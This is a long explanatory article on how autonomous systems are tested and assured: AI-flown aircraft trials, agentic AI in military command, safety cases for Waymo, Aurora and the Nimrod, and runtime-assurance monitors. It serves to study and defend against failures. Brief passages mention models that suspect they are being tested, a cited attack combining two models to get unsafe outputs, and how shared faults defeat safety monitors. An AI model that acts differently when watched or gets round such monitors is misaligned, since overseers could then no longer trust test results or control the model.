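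The flights also reveal little about how much fighting skill the programs lost outside the simulator. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the military did not disclose who won. But winning wasn't the main aim. According to Kohler, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot said dogfighting was a problem to solve so that they could start testing AI in the air.

Since then, testers have replaced more of the simulated parts with real ones. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 AI programs in the X-62A intercepted airborne targets 27 times over eight flights, using an infrared sensor on the aircraft to find them. This is harder than chasing a simulated opponent, whose position a computer can supply exactly, because a real sensor gives noisy data and can lose its target. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI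 program was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force is also flying prototypes of its collaborative combat aircraft. Stassis (2026) reported in October, in *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, that the YFQ-48A had flown autonomously weeks after officials said they intended to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. Later that month, Singsit (2026) described a test in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* in which the Air Force directed another model, the YFQ-44A, from an F-22 in flight.

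Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI systems, and combat at longer distances as the next step. Prototype Collaborative Combat Aircraft have begun to practise this. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that the prototypes had flown in formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, using software from Shield AI.

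In the newest test, the YFQ-42A fired a real AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. Stassis (2026) reported the shot on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. A shot like this can show that the missile leaves the bay safely, but not that it would hit a real aircraft or that the YFQ-42A's sensors would find one.

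These tests are strong evidence that skills learned in simulation carry over to real aircraft. They show that an aircraft can do something at least once, in conditions the testers chose and without a real enemy trying to interfere. An official who has to approve 500 aircraft also needs to know how often they would fail and in what circumstances. A large exercise called Emerald Flag may help. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described it in September as a new opportunity to see how the drones work with crewed aircraft. Testers control less of what happens in a large exercise, so the conditions are closer to those of service.

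### When the system changes

Even a perfectly realistic test result applies only to the system as it was when tested. Each software update, new sensor or recalibration can change the system enough that the result no longer holds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against assuming that evidence for one configuration remains valid after any material change.

In practice, testers apply that advice by asking which evidence a change could affect. If they repeated every test after every update, the X-62A's team could never have flown a new version within hours. New camera software in the supply truck doesn't change how well the brakes grip, so the old brake tests still count, but it could change every result that depended on recognising a road worker.

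Regression testing is the usual way to check whether an update has broken anything that used to work. Testers keep a set of trials that earlier versions passed and run the new version through them. This catches many mistakes with little effort, but only in situations the saved trials cover. It is also less reliable for learned software, because retraining a neural network to recognise workers in yellow vests may change millions of numbers that also help it to recognise traffic cones. In a conventional program, programmers who edit one rule can often work out which functions use it.

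If the system doesn't always behave the same way, the testers also have to allow for chance. Suppose the truck passes a difficult trial 18 times out of 20 with the old software and 16 times out of 20 with the new. The update may have made the truck worse, but a difference this size could easily be luck. The testers would need about 200 runs of that one trial with each version to have a four in five chance of detecting a real drop in the pass rate from 90 to 80 per cent.

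Some systems could change without an update, by continuing to learn in service. The Department of Defense calls this dynamic learning and says it isn't yet widespread. It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The lesson might prevent the vehicle from getting stuck again, but might also keep it off dirt roads that it needs to use. The change could be so slight that hardly anyone would notice.

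Learning can also erase earlier skills. If a vehicle spends months on quiet roads, what it learns there may gradually replace its training for ambushes, which are rare but matter a great deal. In the extreme case, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting, new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. The results of tests done before deployment would then no longer apply to the system in service.

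Engineers can prevent this by switching the learning off. The Department still sees a risk in that, because an enemy can study a system that always responds the same way and learn how to exploit it. A military that refused to use learning systems because it couldn't keep its test evidence current might lose an advantage.

### AI agents in military command

The problem is harder with AI agents. An agent can keep notes from earlier work, decide which sources to consult and pass tasks to other agents. Its behaviour therefore depends on context that builds up during use, and testers cannot fully predict that context or hold it constant.

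The Pentagon has started to introduce agents of this kind. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for the system.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined what must be true of a system for its test results to hold in service. Command and control is the work of directing military forces, including gathering information, planning and coordinating units. The researchers reviewed 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices for testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, in four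 groups, and argue that AI agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What established tests assume | How an agent can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe in advance the system's relevant behaviour, its inputs, and the tools and platforms it connects to | It makes up new courses of action, chooses its own sources and may gain new tools after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample one steady process, results stay valid until someone declares a change, and the goal stays fixed | Small variations build up over many steps, memories accumulate and priorities shift |
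| Composability | A component's test results remain a good guide once it is part of a larger system | It works from whatever another agent has just written |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it | It may work too fast, or change too much, for an operator to follow |

**Specifiability.** Testers who can't try every input normally sort the inputs into classes that the system should treat alike, and try one example from each. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent recommends how to allocate forces across a theatre of war. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the first.

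A tester who knew that timing mattered could divide the class more finely. But the agent assembles its proposals from units, tools and data as it works, and nobody can list in advance every combination that needs its own class. The inputs are just as hard to hold constant. If testers cut off one source of reports to see how the recommendations change, the agent may start consulting others, and the testers then can't easily tell which change affected the recommendations. When new units join the command, the agent includes them in its calculations even if no test has covered them.

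**Stability.** Another agent in the paper maintains a shared picture of the ships, aircraft and submarines around a naval task group. It carries information from one watch to the next so that the officer coming on duty doesn't have to start afresh, but it doesn't mark which parts are its own inferences. Suppose it infers at two in the morning that a slow contact is a fishing boat. The officer who takes over at eight may see "fishing boat" and assume that somebody identified it.

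The agent's behaviour now depends partly on memory that didn't exist when the testers examined the agent. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing prompts anyone to retest the agent. Freezing the memory would keep the test evidence current, but it would also stop the agent from carrying information between watches, which was the reason for using it.

Long tasks also make an agent's behaviour harder to repeat, because each step depends on the one before. If an agent had a 2 per cent chance of departing from its previous run at each step, it would repeat a 50-step task exactly only about 36 per cent of the time. This variation isn't necessarily a fault, because different paths can lead to equally good answers, but testers have to measure it before they can tell whether the agent has changed. They also need to distinguish an agent that has sensibly revised its priorities after new intelligence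 from one that has misunderstood its commander, since both can produce the same output.

**Composability.** In the paper's planning scenario, one agent divides a campaign plan among three others, which plan supplies, strikes, and intelligence collection. Each may produce a sound plan, but the plans may make conflicting assumptions about where the forces will be and when. Testers who examined the agents separately would find nothing wrong. Human staff officers might have noticed the conflict while talking to one another, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

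Some experimental evidence indicates that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models. Attacked separately, each model produced them less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, not a planning system, so the figures don't apply to military staffs. Testing the whole group together is an obvious response, but it isn't always informative. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, whom the paper also cites, found that for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

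**Supervisability.** The force-allocation agent is also hard to supervise, because it produces recommendations as fast as the situation changes, however many officers are available to check them. An officer who receives 30 recommendations an hour has two minutes for each. If fighting intensifies and the number rises to 300, the officer has 12 seconds for each, just when mistakes matter most. A high approval rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because it could mean either that the agent is reliable or that officers have stopped checking. As with the Patriot crews, having a person formally in charge doesn't show that the person is exercising judgement.

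Being tested may affect how an AI model behaves. Some models' outputs include suspicions that the model is being tested, which makes it harder to predict from the results how it will behave in real use.

### What testers can still claim about agents

Richard and colleagues inferred most of these problems from descriptions of agents and test methods. They ran no experiments, so they can't say how quickly test evidence about a naval agent would go out of date, or how often separately tested agents would produce conflicting plans. They worked mainly from public documents and about a dozen interviews. Classified programmes may have solved some of the problems, and experienced testers may have workable habits that aren't in any manual. The paper gives good reason to doubt that a commander could justify broad confidence in a system like Agent Network from the methods the military has published,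 but it doesn't establish that this or any other particular system is unfit for use.

The researchers are more hopeful about claims limited to an agent in a defined role and setting, which they think testers could support if certain methods mature. Testers would have to judge the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer, measure how much its behaviour varies between runs, and turn the most important limits into rules that software can check before the agent acts.

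The published methods cannot support a claim as broad as "the naval agent keeps an accurate picture of the sea". A narrower claim might cover one task group with a fixed set of sensors and an agent that only advises. It might state that the agent records a source for every contact, and that in repeated runs from the same starting memory it misidentifies no more than a given share of them. That claim would not cover how the agent performs after a month at sea, when it has a memory that no tester has seen. Some of the evidence would have to come from service. Richard and colleagues therefore want officials to set conditions under which the original evidence expires, and to make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

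## Assurance cases: the argument from evidence to claim

Even a narrow claim about the naval agent would need several kinds of evidence, such as repeated runs, an analysis of its software and records from service. Someone then has to explain why this evidence supports the claim. Engineers call the written explanation an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is about safety. It consists of the claim, the evidence and an argument connecting them.

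In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard gave it its present form in the 1990s. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal reasoning, in which evidence can support a conclusion without strictly proving it. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before approval.

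*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that carmakers can no longer justify releasing an automated vehicle just by collecting the documents that the relevant standards require. It notes that international rules require a safety argument before regulators approve such a vehicle.

### A case for the supply truck

Suppose an army wants to certify its driverless supply truck for an easy task, driving between two depots on one base. The top claim might be that the truck is acceptably safe to carry supplies without a driver between the two depots, in daylight and at up to 20 km/h. Nobody can test such a general claim directly, so the assurance case breaks it into sub-claims that specific evidence can support. The evidence in this example is invented.

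| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The truck stops before it hits a person in its path | The camera software recognised a person at 25 metres or more in all 300 track trials. The truck stopped within 10 metres in every brake test at 20 km/h. A formal proof shows that the software never lets the truck exceed 20 km/h, provided the speed sensor and brakes work. |
| If a part fails, the truck comes to a safe stop | Engineers analysed what each failure would do. Testers disconnected sensors, computers and brake lines in 60 trials. |
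| The truck runs only where and when the other two sub-claims hold | The truck refused to leave its mapped route or start after dark in every test. Base records show that repair crews stay off the route while it runs. |

The argument for the first sub-claim combines the camera trials with the brake tests, because neither alone shows that the truck will notice a person and stop. The truck recognises a person at 25 metres and needs 10 metres to stop, so it has 15 metres to spare. The brake tests apply only up to 20 km/h, and the proof shows that the truck stays within that limit. Without this argument, an official who had only the passed tests couldn't tell whether 25 metres was far enough or whether a test was missing.

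Writing the argument down also exposes the unsupported assumption that nobody will step into the road less than 10 metres in front of the truck. A soldier could easily do so from between two parked vehicles. The army could ban parking along the route, or have the truck slow down beside parked vehicles, and then add evidence that the measure works.

Dust could defeat the case. In dry weather, a vehicle in front may raise so much that a person becomes visible only at 8 metres, but the testers ran all 300 camera trials on a clean track. The failure checks wouldn't help, because the camera would be working normally, and nothing in the third row requires the truck to stay parked on dusty days. The top claim would then be false even though all the evidence was accurate. Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The team would have to show that the truck can cope with dust, change the truck, or narrow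 the claim to exclude dusty conditions.

The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases to its testers as a way to organise test data and other evidence. It advises teams to write the case while they develop the system, so that they can still change the design if they find a problem like the dust, and to document possible defeaters and the answers to them. It also warns that cases take a lot of time and become hard to manage for complex systems.

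### What Waymo and Aurora claimed

UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles, requires a case that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. It lists the minimum topics to consider but doesn't prescribe how to structure the case. The list can remind a developer to consider visibility, but the developer still has to argue that 300 trials are enough.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case. The top claim is that the taxi service, including its remote assistance and other support, poses no unreasonable risk. US law sets the same requirement for vehicles on public roads.

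For each test method, Waymo then makes the sub-claims that the pass mark is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the software meets it. For example, one method puts the software into conflicts that another road user starts. To pass, the software has to do at least as well as a computer model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Waymo has to justify both the comparison with that model and the quality of the tests. It needs other methods for conflicts that its own software starts.

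Favarò and colleagues published Waymo's method but not the case itself, which was still in development. By then Waymo was already running driverless taxis in Arizona and California. It had made its earlier launch decisions through internal readiness reviews, which judged whether a particular version was ready for a particular deployment. Waymo had described its test methods publicly in 2020, but outsiders had no formal case to examine.

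Aurora, which runs driverless freight trucks in Texas, made more of its case public before its launch. *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) said the company would complete a safety case for its route between Dallas and Houston before removing the operators from its trucks. The top claim was that the trucks were "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". It rested on claims that the trucks drive proficiently, fail safely and withstand threats such as cyberattacks, and that the company keeps improving them and is trustworthy. Aurora's earlier cases, for trucks with an operator on board, had included claims about operators' training and their ability to control the truck. Those claims no longer applied without operators, so Aurora had to support other claims about driverless operation.

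Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes how the company "closes" a claim. A team defines in advance what evidence would be enough, staff from across the company collect it, and Aurora's safety-case leads assess it and can demand more. At the end of October 2024, Aurora put its progress towards closing the case at 97 per cent. That figure measured how much of the case was complete rather than how safe the trucks were, and the unfinished part could have included the most important claim. A case can also be finished without the truck passing every test, because a board of Aurora's senior leaders can accept the remaining risk when the truck fails to meet a requirement.

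Aurora's evidence included simulations of fatal truck crashes that happened on the route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora found that the software would have prevented all 29. As with Waymo's similar study in Chandler, these simulations can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause.

Driverless deliveries began in late April 2025, after Aurora closed its safety case. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas* reported just over 1,200 driverless miles. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over that distance would show only that failures were rarer than one in 400 miles. Nearly all the justification for the launch therefore had to come from other evidence in the safety case.

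### What the auditors checked

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims and choosing evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. TÜV SÜD concluded that the programme met an industry guide and an international standard. Waymo didn't report any check of whether the claims were true.

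An audit of Aurora that Business Wire publicised in July 2024, before the launch, covered the company's safety expertise, policies and culture. In 2026, when the trucks had been running without drivers for about a year, the autonomous-vehicle safety consultancy Edge Case reviewed the structure of Aurora's whole safety case. Edge Case itself chose which claims to examine, and concluded that evidence supported those claims.

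A sample can easily miss a single serious mistake. If a case had 500 claims and one was badly wrong, a random sample of 50 would include it only one time in ten. An experienced auditor could improve on those odds by picking the claims that matter most. Edge Case also wasn't fully independent, because Aurora hired it and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no role in selecting projects or influencing reports.

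### The Nimrod and Leveson's critique

Auditors who check only the process can approve a very bad safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, a British lawyer, listed this among a dozen common failings of military safety cases after investigating the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. The reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

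A safety case from 2004–05 declared the Nimrod safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says it left 40 per cent of the risks without a proper answer, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed.

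After the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, the people involved widely assumed that it was "safe anyway", according to the summary of the inquiry in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. They treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave says that people preparing military safety cases tended to argue that equipment was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe.

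Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises this as a general objection to the method. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to write such an argument tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. To support the truck's first sub-claim, they might run another hundred camera trials on the clean track, while an analyst who started by asking how the truck could hit someone would be more likely to think of dust.

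Leveson, cited by Favarò and colleagues, also complains that safety assurance tends to come after development is over. Habli and colleagues reject the idea that teams write safety cases only at the end, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, citing research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

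Wilkinson's review of Leveson's paper said that it contains useful reminders of the method's limits but doesn't show that safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when properly used. He recommended that the armed forces write short "risk cases" themselves, with front-line crews and maintainers playing a major part.

### Making authors look for doubts

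Waymo changed its template in response to Leveson's criticism. Next to each argument and its evidence, writers must now state the limitations and at least one counter-argument. This should make them consider objections they would otherwise have ignored. But the counter-argument column is for alternatives that Waymo rejected and its reasons for rejecting them, so it will fill up with objections the writers think they can answer. For the truck, "Why not use radar as well?" would fit there. The dust problem would have to go under limitations, and it would be listed only if someone had thought of it.

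Independent reviewers may think of doubts that the writers of a case missed. At Waymo, safety experts who didn't develop the test methods write the case, the owners of those methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. All of them work for the company that wants to launch, but an outside reviewer doesn't necessarily solve that problem. The extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that the Nimrod's case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Reviewers also need the time and expertise to challenge the substance of a case, and a way to block its approval if they find a serious fault.

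Some researchers also want authors to assign a confidence level to each step, so that weak steps stand out. If officials are 95 per cent confident in each of the truck's three sub-claims, their confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85 per cent. In a larger case with 100 claims, each 99 per cent certain and independent of the others, the chance that all are true is only 37 per cent.

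That doesn't mean the system has a 63 per cent chance of being unsafe, because some claims support each other and a mistake in one may be harmless. To calculate a meaningful total, the people making the case would have to know how the claims depend on one another, and they usually have to guess. The Department of Defense lists overall confidence as hard to assess. The individual ratings may still help people decide where to look for more evidence, even if nobody can combine them reliably.

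### Evidence that assurance cases help

There is little evidence on whether assurance cases lead to better decisions. When Habli and colleagues reviewed the research in 2021, they found almost no systematic studies of whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same time and money. The main evaluation they cite, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on earlier literature and interviews. Many practitioners were positive about the method, but they were judging their own work. The reviewers considered reports of large projects that had used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

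A proper experiment would be expensive because two teams would have to assess the same system, one with a safety case and one without, and few companies would pay for the work twice. Accidents are also too rare to show quickly which team made better decisions. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety methods lack this kind of evidence too, so safety cases should be judged against alternatives such as standards that specify exactly what engineers must do. They suggest observing how engineers use safety cases, to find out whether writing one helps them understand their system. A cheaper experiment might be to give reviewers safety cases with known faults and count how many they find, though this would test the review more than the method as a whole.

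### Evidence besides tests

The second premise of the argument about deployment is that confidence in an autonomous system must come mainly from test and evaluation. An assurance case can also include other kinds of evidence, such as the proof about the truck's speed and the engineers' failure analysis, which can cover combinations of failures too dangerous to try on a track. It could also help justify the strong prior confidence that Zhao and colleagues' method needs.

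Experience in service can also count as evidence, but only with an argument that future use will resemble past use. The case for the Nimrod lacked that argument. The aircraft had aged, its maintenance problems were growing, and the air force had been using it more heavily. It also had a history of fuel leaks, which should have counted against it.

These other kinds of evidence still depend partly on tests. The proof assumes that the truck's brakes work, and only a brake test can show that they do. Testing is almost the only way to show that the camera recognises people, so the second premise is strong for that claim and much weaker for the claim about the truck's speed limit.

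## Runtime assurance: safety limits enforced in operation

The supply truck's speed limit is easier to guarantee than its ability to recognise people, because a small piece of software can hold the truck to 20 km/h whatever speed the route planner outputs. Engineers then don't have to show that the planner never outputs a higher speed. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to other hazards. A simple, trusted monitor checks the system during operation and takes control away from the complicated software when the system gets too close to a limit.

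### Controller, monitor, switch and backup

Suppose a neural network flies an uncrewed aircraft that must stay at least 300 metres above the ground. Engineers call this controller untrusted, which means only that nobody has verified it to the required standard, though it may fly very well.

The monitor reads the aircraft's altitude and rate of descent and calculates whether the aircraft can still pull up in time. While it can, a switch passes the neural network's commands to the control surfaces unchanged. When little time remains, the switch connects the backup controller instead, which levels the wings and pulls up. The backup can't carry out the mission, but it is simple enough to test thoroughly.

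The switch has to happen well above 300 metres. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 60 metres a second. The monitor, switch and control surfaces take one second to respond, and the backup can then reduce the descent rate by 20 metres a second every second. The aircraft loses 60 metres during the delay and another 90 while pulling up (60² ÷ (2 × 20)), so the monitor has to trigger the switch at 450 metres. If it waited until 400 metres, the aircraft would still be within its limit, but it would sink to 250 metres whatever the backup did.

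At twice the descent rate, the aircraft would lose 480 metres, and the backup would have to take over at 780 metres. A fixed trigger altitude would be too low for a steep dive or needlessly high for a gentle descent, so the monitor has to keep recalculating it.

The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that satisfy the limit now from the smaller set in which the backup can keep satisfying it indefinitely. The monitor has to keep the system inside the smaller set. The backup must also end in a state it can maintain, so a car can stop, an aeroplane can fly in a circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

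The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. During flight, the system predicts the path this recovery manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre when that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain.

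### What the monitor saves in testing

Suppose the neural network would break the altitude limit once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent this one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the aircraft breaks the limit about once in a million hours.

Testers would need to fly the whole system for about 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years for one aircraft, to show that rate with 95 per cent confidence by the rule of three. Showing the failure rate of the monitor and backup takes only about 3,000 failure-free demands, and supporting the claim about the neural network takes about 3,000 hours without a breach. Testers can then be at least 90 per cent confident that both claims are true.

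Testers save time only if they create the demands deliberately. Waiting for the neural network to make 3,000 mistakes by itself would take the same 3 million hours. Instead, they can order the aircraft to dive towards an imaginary ground set at a safe height. At ten minutes a dive, 3,000 dives take 500 hours. But the dives have to resemble the mistakes the neural network would make, and the testers may not know what those are.

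Real systems may also fall short of the figures in this example. Hobbs and colleagues give the F-16 system's reliability as 98 per cent. If that means the system fails in one dangerous dive out of 50, it reduces the risk by a factor of 50, not 1,000.

Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to verifying every component during design, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. In the paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, write that the monitor, switch and backup must meet the same level of assurance that the complex controller would otherwise have needed. That level is easier to reach for these parts because they are simpler than the controller.

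For the most critical functions, with a target of one failure in a billion hours, the monitor and backup for the same neural network could fail only once in a million demands. To show this by testing alone, testers would have to stage about 3 million dives, so engineers would also need mathematical proof or other evidence.

ASTM also intends the standard to let engineers upgrade the complex controller after certification without repeating most of the process. The monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works, so evidence about the monitor can still apply after an update. But the update may change the overall failure rate. If a new version broke the limit once in 100 hours, the aircraft would break it about once in 100,000 hours, even with the same monitor and backup. The standard warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

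The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance partly because it lets testers explore riskier behaviour without losing the vehicle, much as the X-62A's safety system did in tests of its AI pilots. The department describes the monitor as a "wrapper" around the software. Adding one makes the system more complex, requires more computing and creates another set of components to verify.

### Faults that defeat both parts

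The arithmetic fails if the neural network and the monitor rely on the same faulty altimeter. If the altimeter reads 200 metres too high, the neural network flies the aircraft too low, and the monitor doesn't intervene because it uses the same wrong reading.

If the altimeter fails this way once in 100,000 hours, it causes only one in 100 of the neural network's breaches. But the monitor stops none of those, so the aircraft breaks its limit about once in 91,000 hours instead of once in a million. The 3,000 staged dives wouldn't reveal the problem if the altimeter worked in all of them.

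*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point for self-driving cars. It represents the car's software as a network of components through which faults can spread. If the monitor uses the output of a component that also feeds the function it is checking, one fault can reach both, and the safety guarantee no longer holds. The monitor may use a component that doesn't feed that function. For example, software that finds lane markings can help it check software that finds obstacles. The guarantee then still covers a failure of the obstacle software alone, but the car is somewhat less safe if the lane and obstacle software fail together.

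A second altimeter of a different type would help the aircraft. ASTM requires an "input manager" that rejects impossible readings and checks that the data are consistent before they reach the monitor or backup. Bad data can also make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues point out that after a navigation failure, the F-16 system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore also monitors its own inputs and must not start a recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed.

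### Monitors that need to recognise obstacles

An altitude limit is easy to monitor because it requires checking only one number. A car's monitor has to detect whether something is in the road, which raises the same perception problem that made the main software hard to verify.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a conventional monitor for a car can't meet three necessary requirements at once: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and catching dangers in a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, lidar, which measures distances with laser light, picks up reflections from snowflakes. A monitor that treats every nearby reflection as an obstacle will brake for snow, while one that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle. Software that reliably distinguishes snow from real obstacles may be too complex to verify.

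Their solution is to make the main controller supply the evidence. The controller removes the snow from the lidar data and gives the monitor a "certificate", a selection of readings that supports continuing to drive. The lidar unit signs the readings so that the controller can't forge them. The monitor then checks the certificate, which is much easier than producing one. Every point must lie beyond the car's stopping distance, the points must extend across the whole lane, and the gaps between them must be small. If all three checks pass, no object both wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance.

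The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti to represent snow. The monitor let the car keep driving through the confetti when there was enough space ahead. The researchers then altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded thin obstacles, which in the test were plastic cables representing fallen branches. This left gaps in the certificate, and the monitor stopped the car. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and the team proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification.

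This is good evidence that a very small monitor can catch some perception mistakes, but a few trials with a model car can't show how often it would fail on a road. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall, thin pole can fit between the points. The monitor still depends on the lidar. If a bug stops the controller from producing a valid certificate, the car will stop on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they concede this is harder to defend when stopping is risky.

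### A neural network in orbit

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" that keeps AI out of spacecraft. The systems have had too little testing to be trusted, and this lack of trust limits their chances to be tested. The paper proposes combining ground tests with two protections in flight. A "watchdog" warns when the controller's performance is likely to fall, and "guardrails", the paper's name for runtime assurance, block unsafe commands.

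The team tried the approach with a neural network that chose where a small satellite should point. The satellite had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the type of processor the satellite used, and eight that also included its control hardware. The processor tests revealed that the software miscalculated pointing commands and sent them too often for the satellite to settle.

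In orbit, the neural network turned the sensor away as the Sun approached. This kept the sensor safe but took it outside the 30-degree limit after about 1,250 seconds. When the team ran the watchdog on the flight data, its performance forecast began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly six minutes earlier. The flight closely matched simulations the team ran afterwards from the satellite's actual starting position.

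One correct warning doesn't show how often the watchdog would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. The researchers left the guardrails' performance to a later paper. The results therefore support their ground tests and, to a lesser extent, the watchdog, but they don't show that runtime assurance would have stopped a dangerous command.

### Safe states and cautious limits

A backup helps only if it can put the system in a safe state. A truck can usually stop safely, but not on a railway crossing or in an ambush. An aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs out. For Patriot, no default action could replace correct identification, because holding fire was safe if the target was a friendly aircraft but potentially disastrous if it was a missile.

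ASTM's answer is that designers must work out where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe, and use the system only there. They can add monitors and backups to fill gaps. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design for a cargo drone that flies over unpopulated areas. If it crosses a set boundary, the monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach people. That backup would be unacceptable on an aircraft with passengers.

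A backup simple enough to verify in advance may be too limited to handle a difficult situation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification, which lets designers use more capable backups. In simulated groups of F-16s, the design provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

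Even with a good backup, a cautious monitor can make a system much less useful. An earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on can respond to a missed obstacle only by stopping the car, and it may brake for objects that aren't in the way. Their version uses lane markings so that it brakes fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane. It can also send the main software the limit its plan would break, so that the software can replan before the backup takes over. Their guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. A filter can also reduce interference by changing the controller's command just enough to make it safe, instead of replacing the controller.

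Most of these methods protect the vehicle without checking whether it can still complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget. A delivery truck that avoids every collision would still fail this check if its detours used up the budget it needed to reach its remaining stops.

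The F-16 system's designers put avoiding harm and interference ahead of preventing collisions. According to the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To decide when the system should act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The designers then set the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained, later than an alert pilot would normally react. They also let pilots reduce the safety margin for low flying or turn the system off.

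## The decision to deploy

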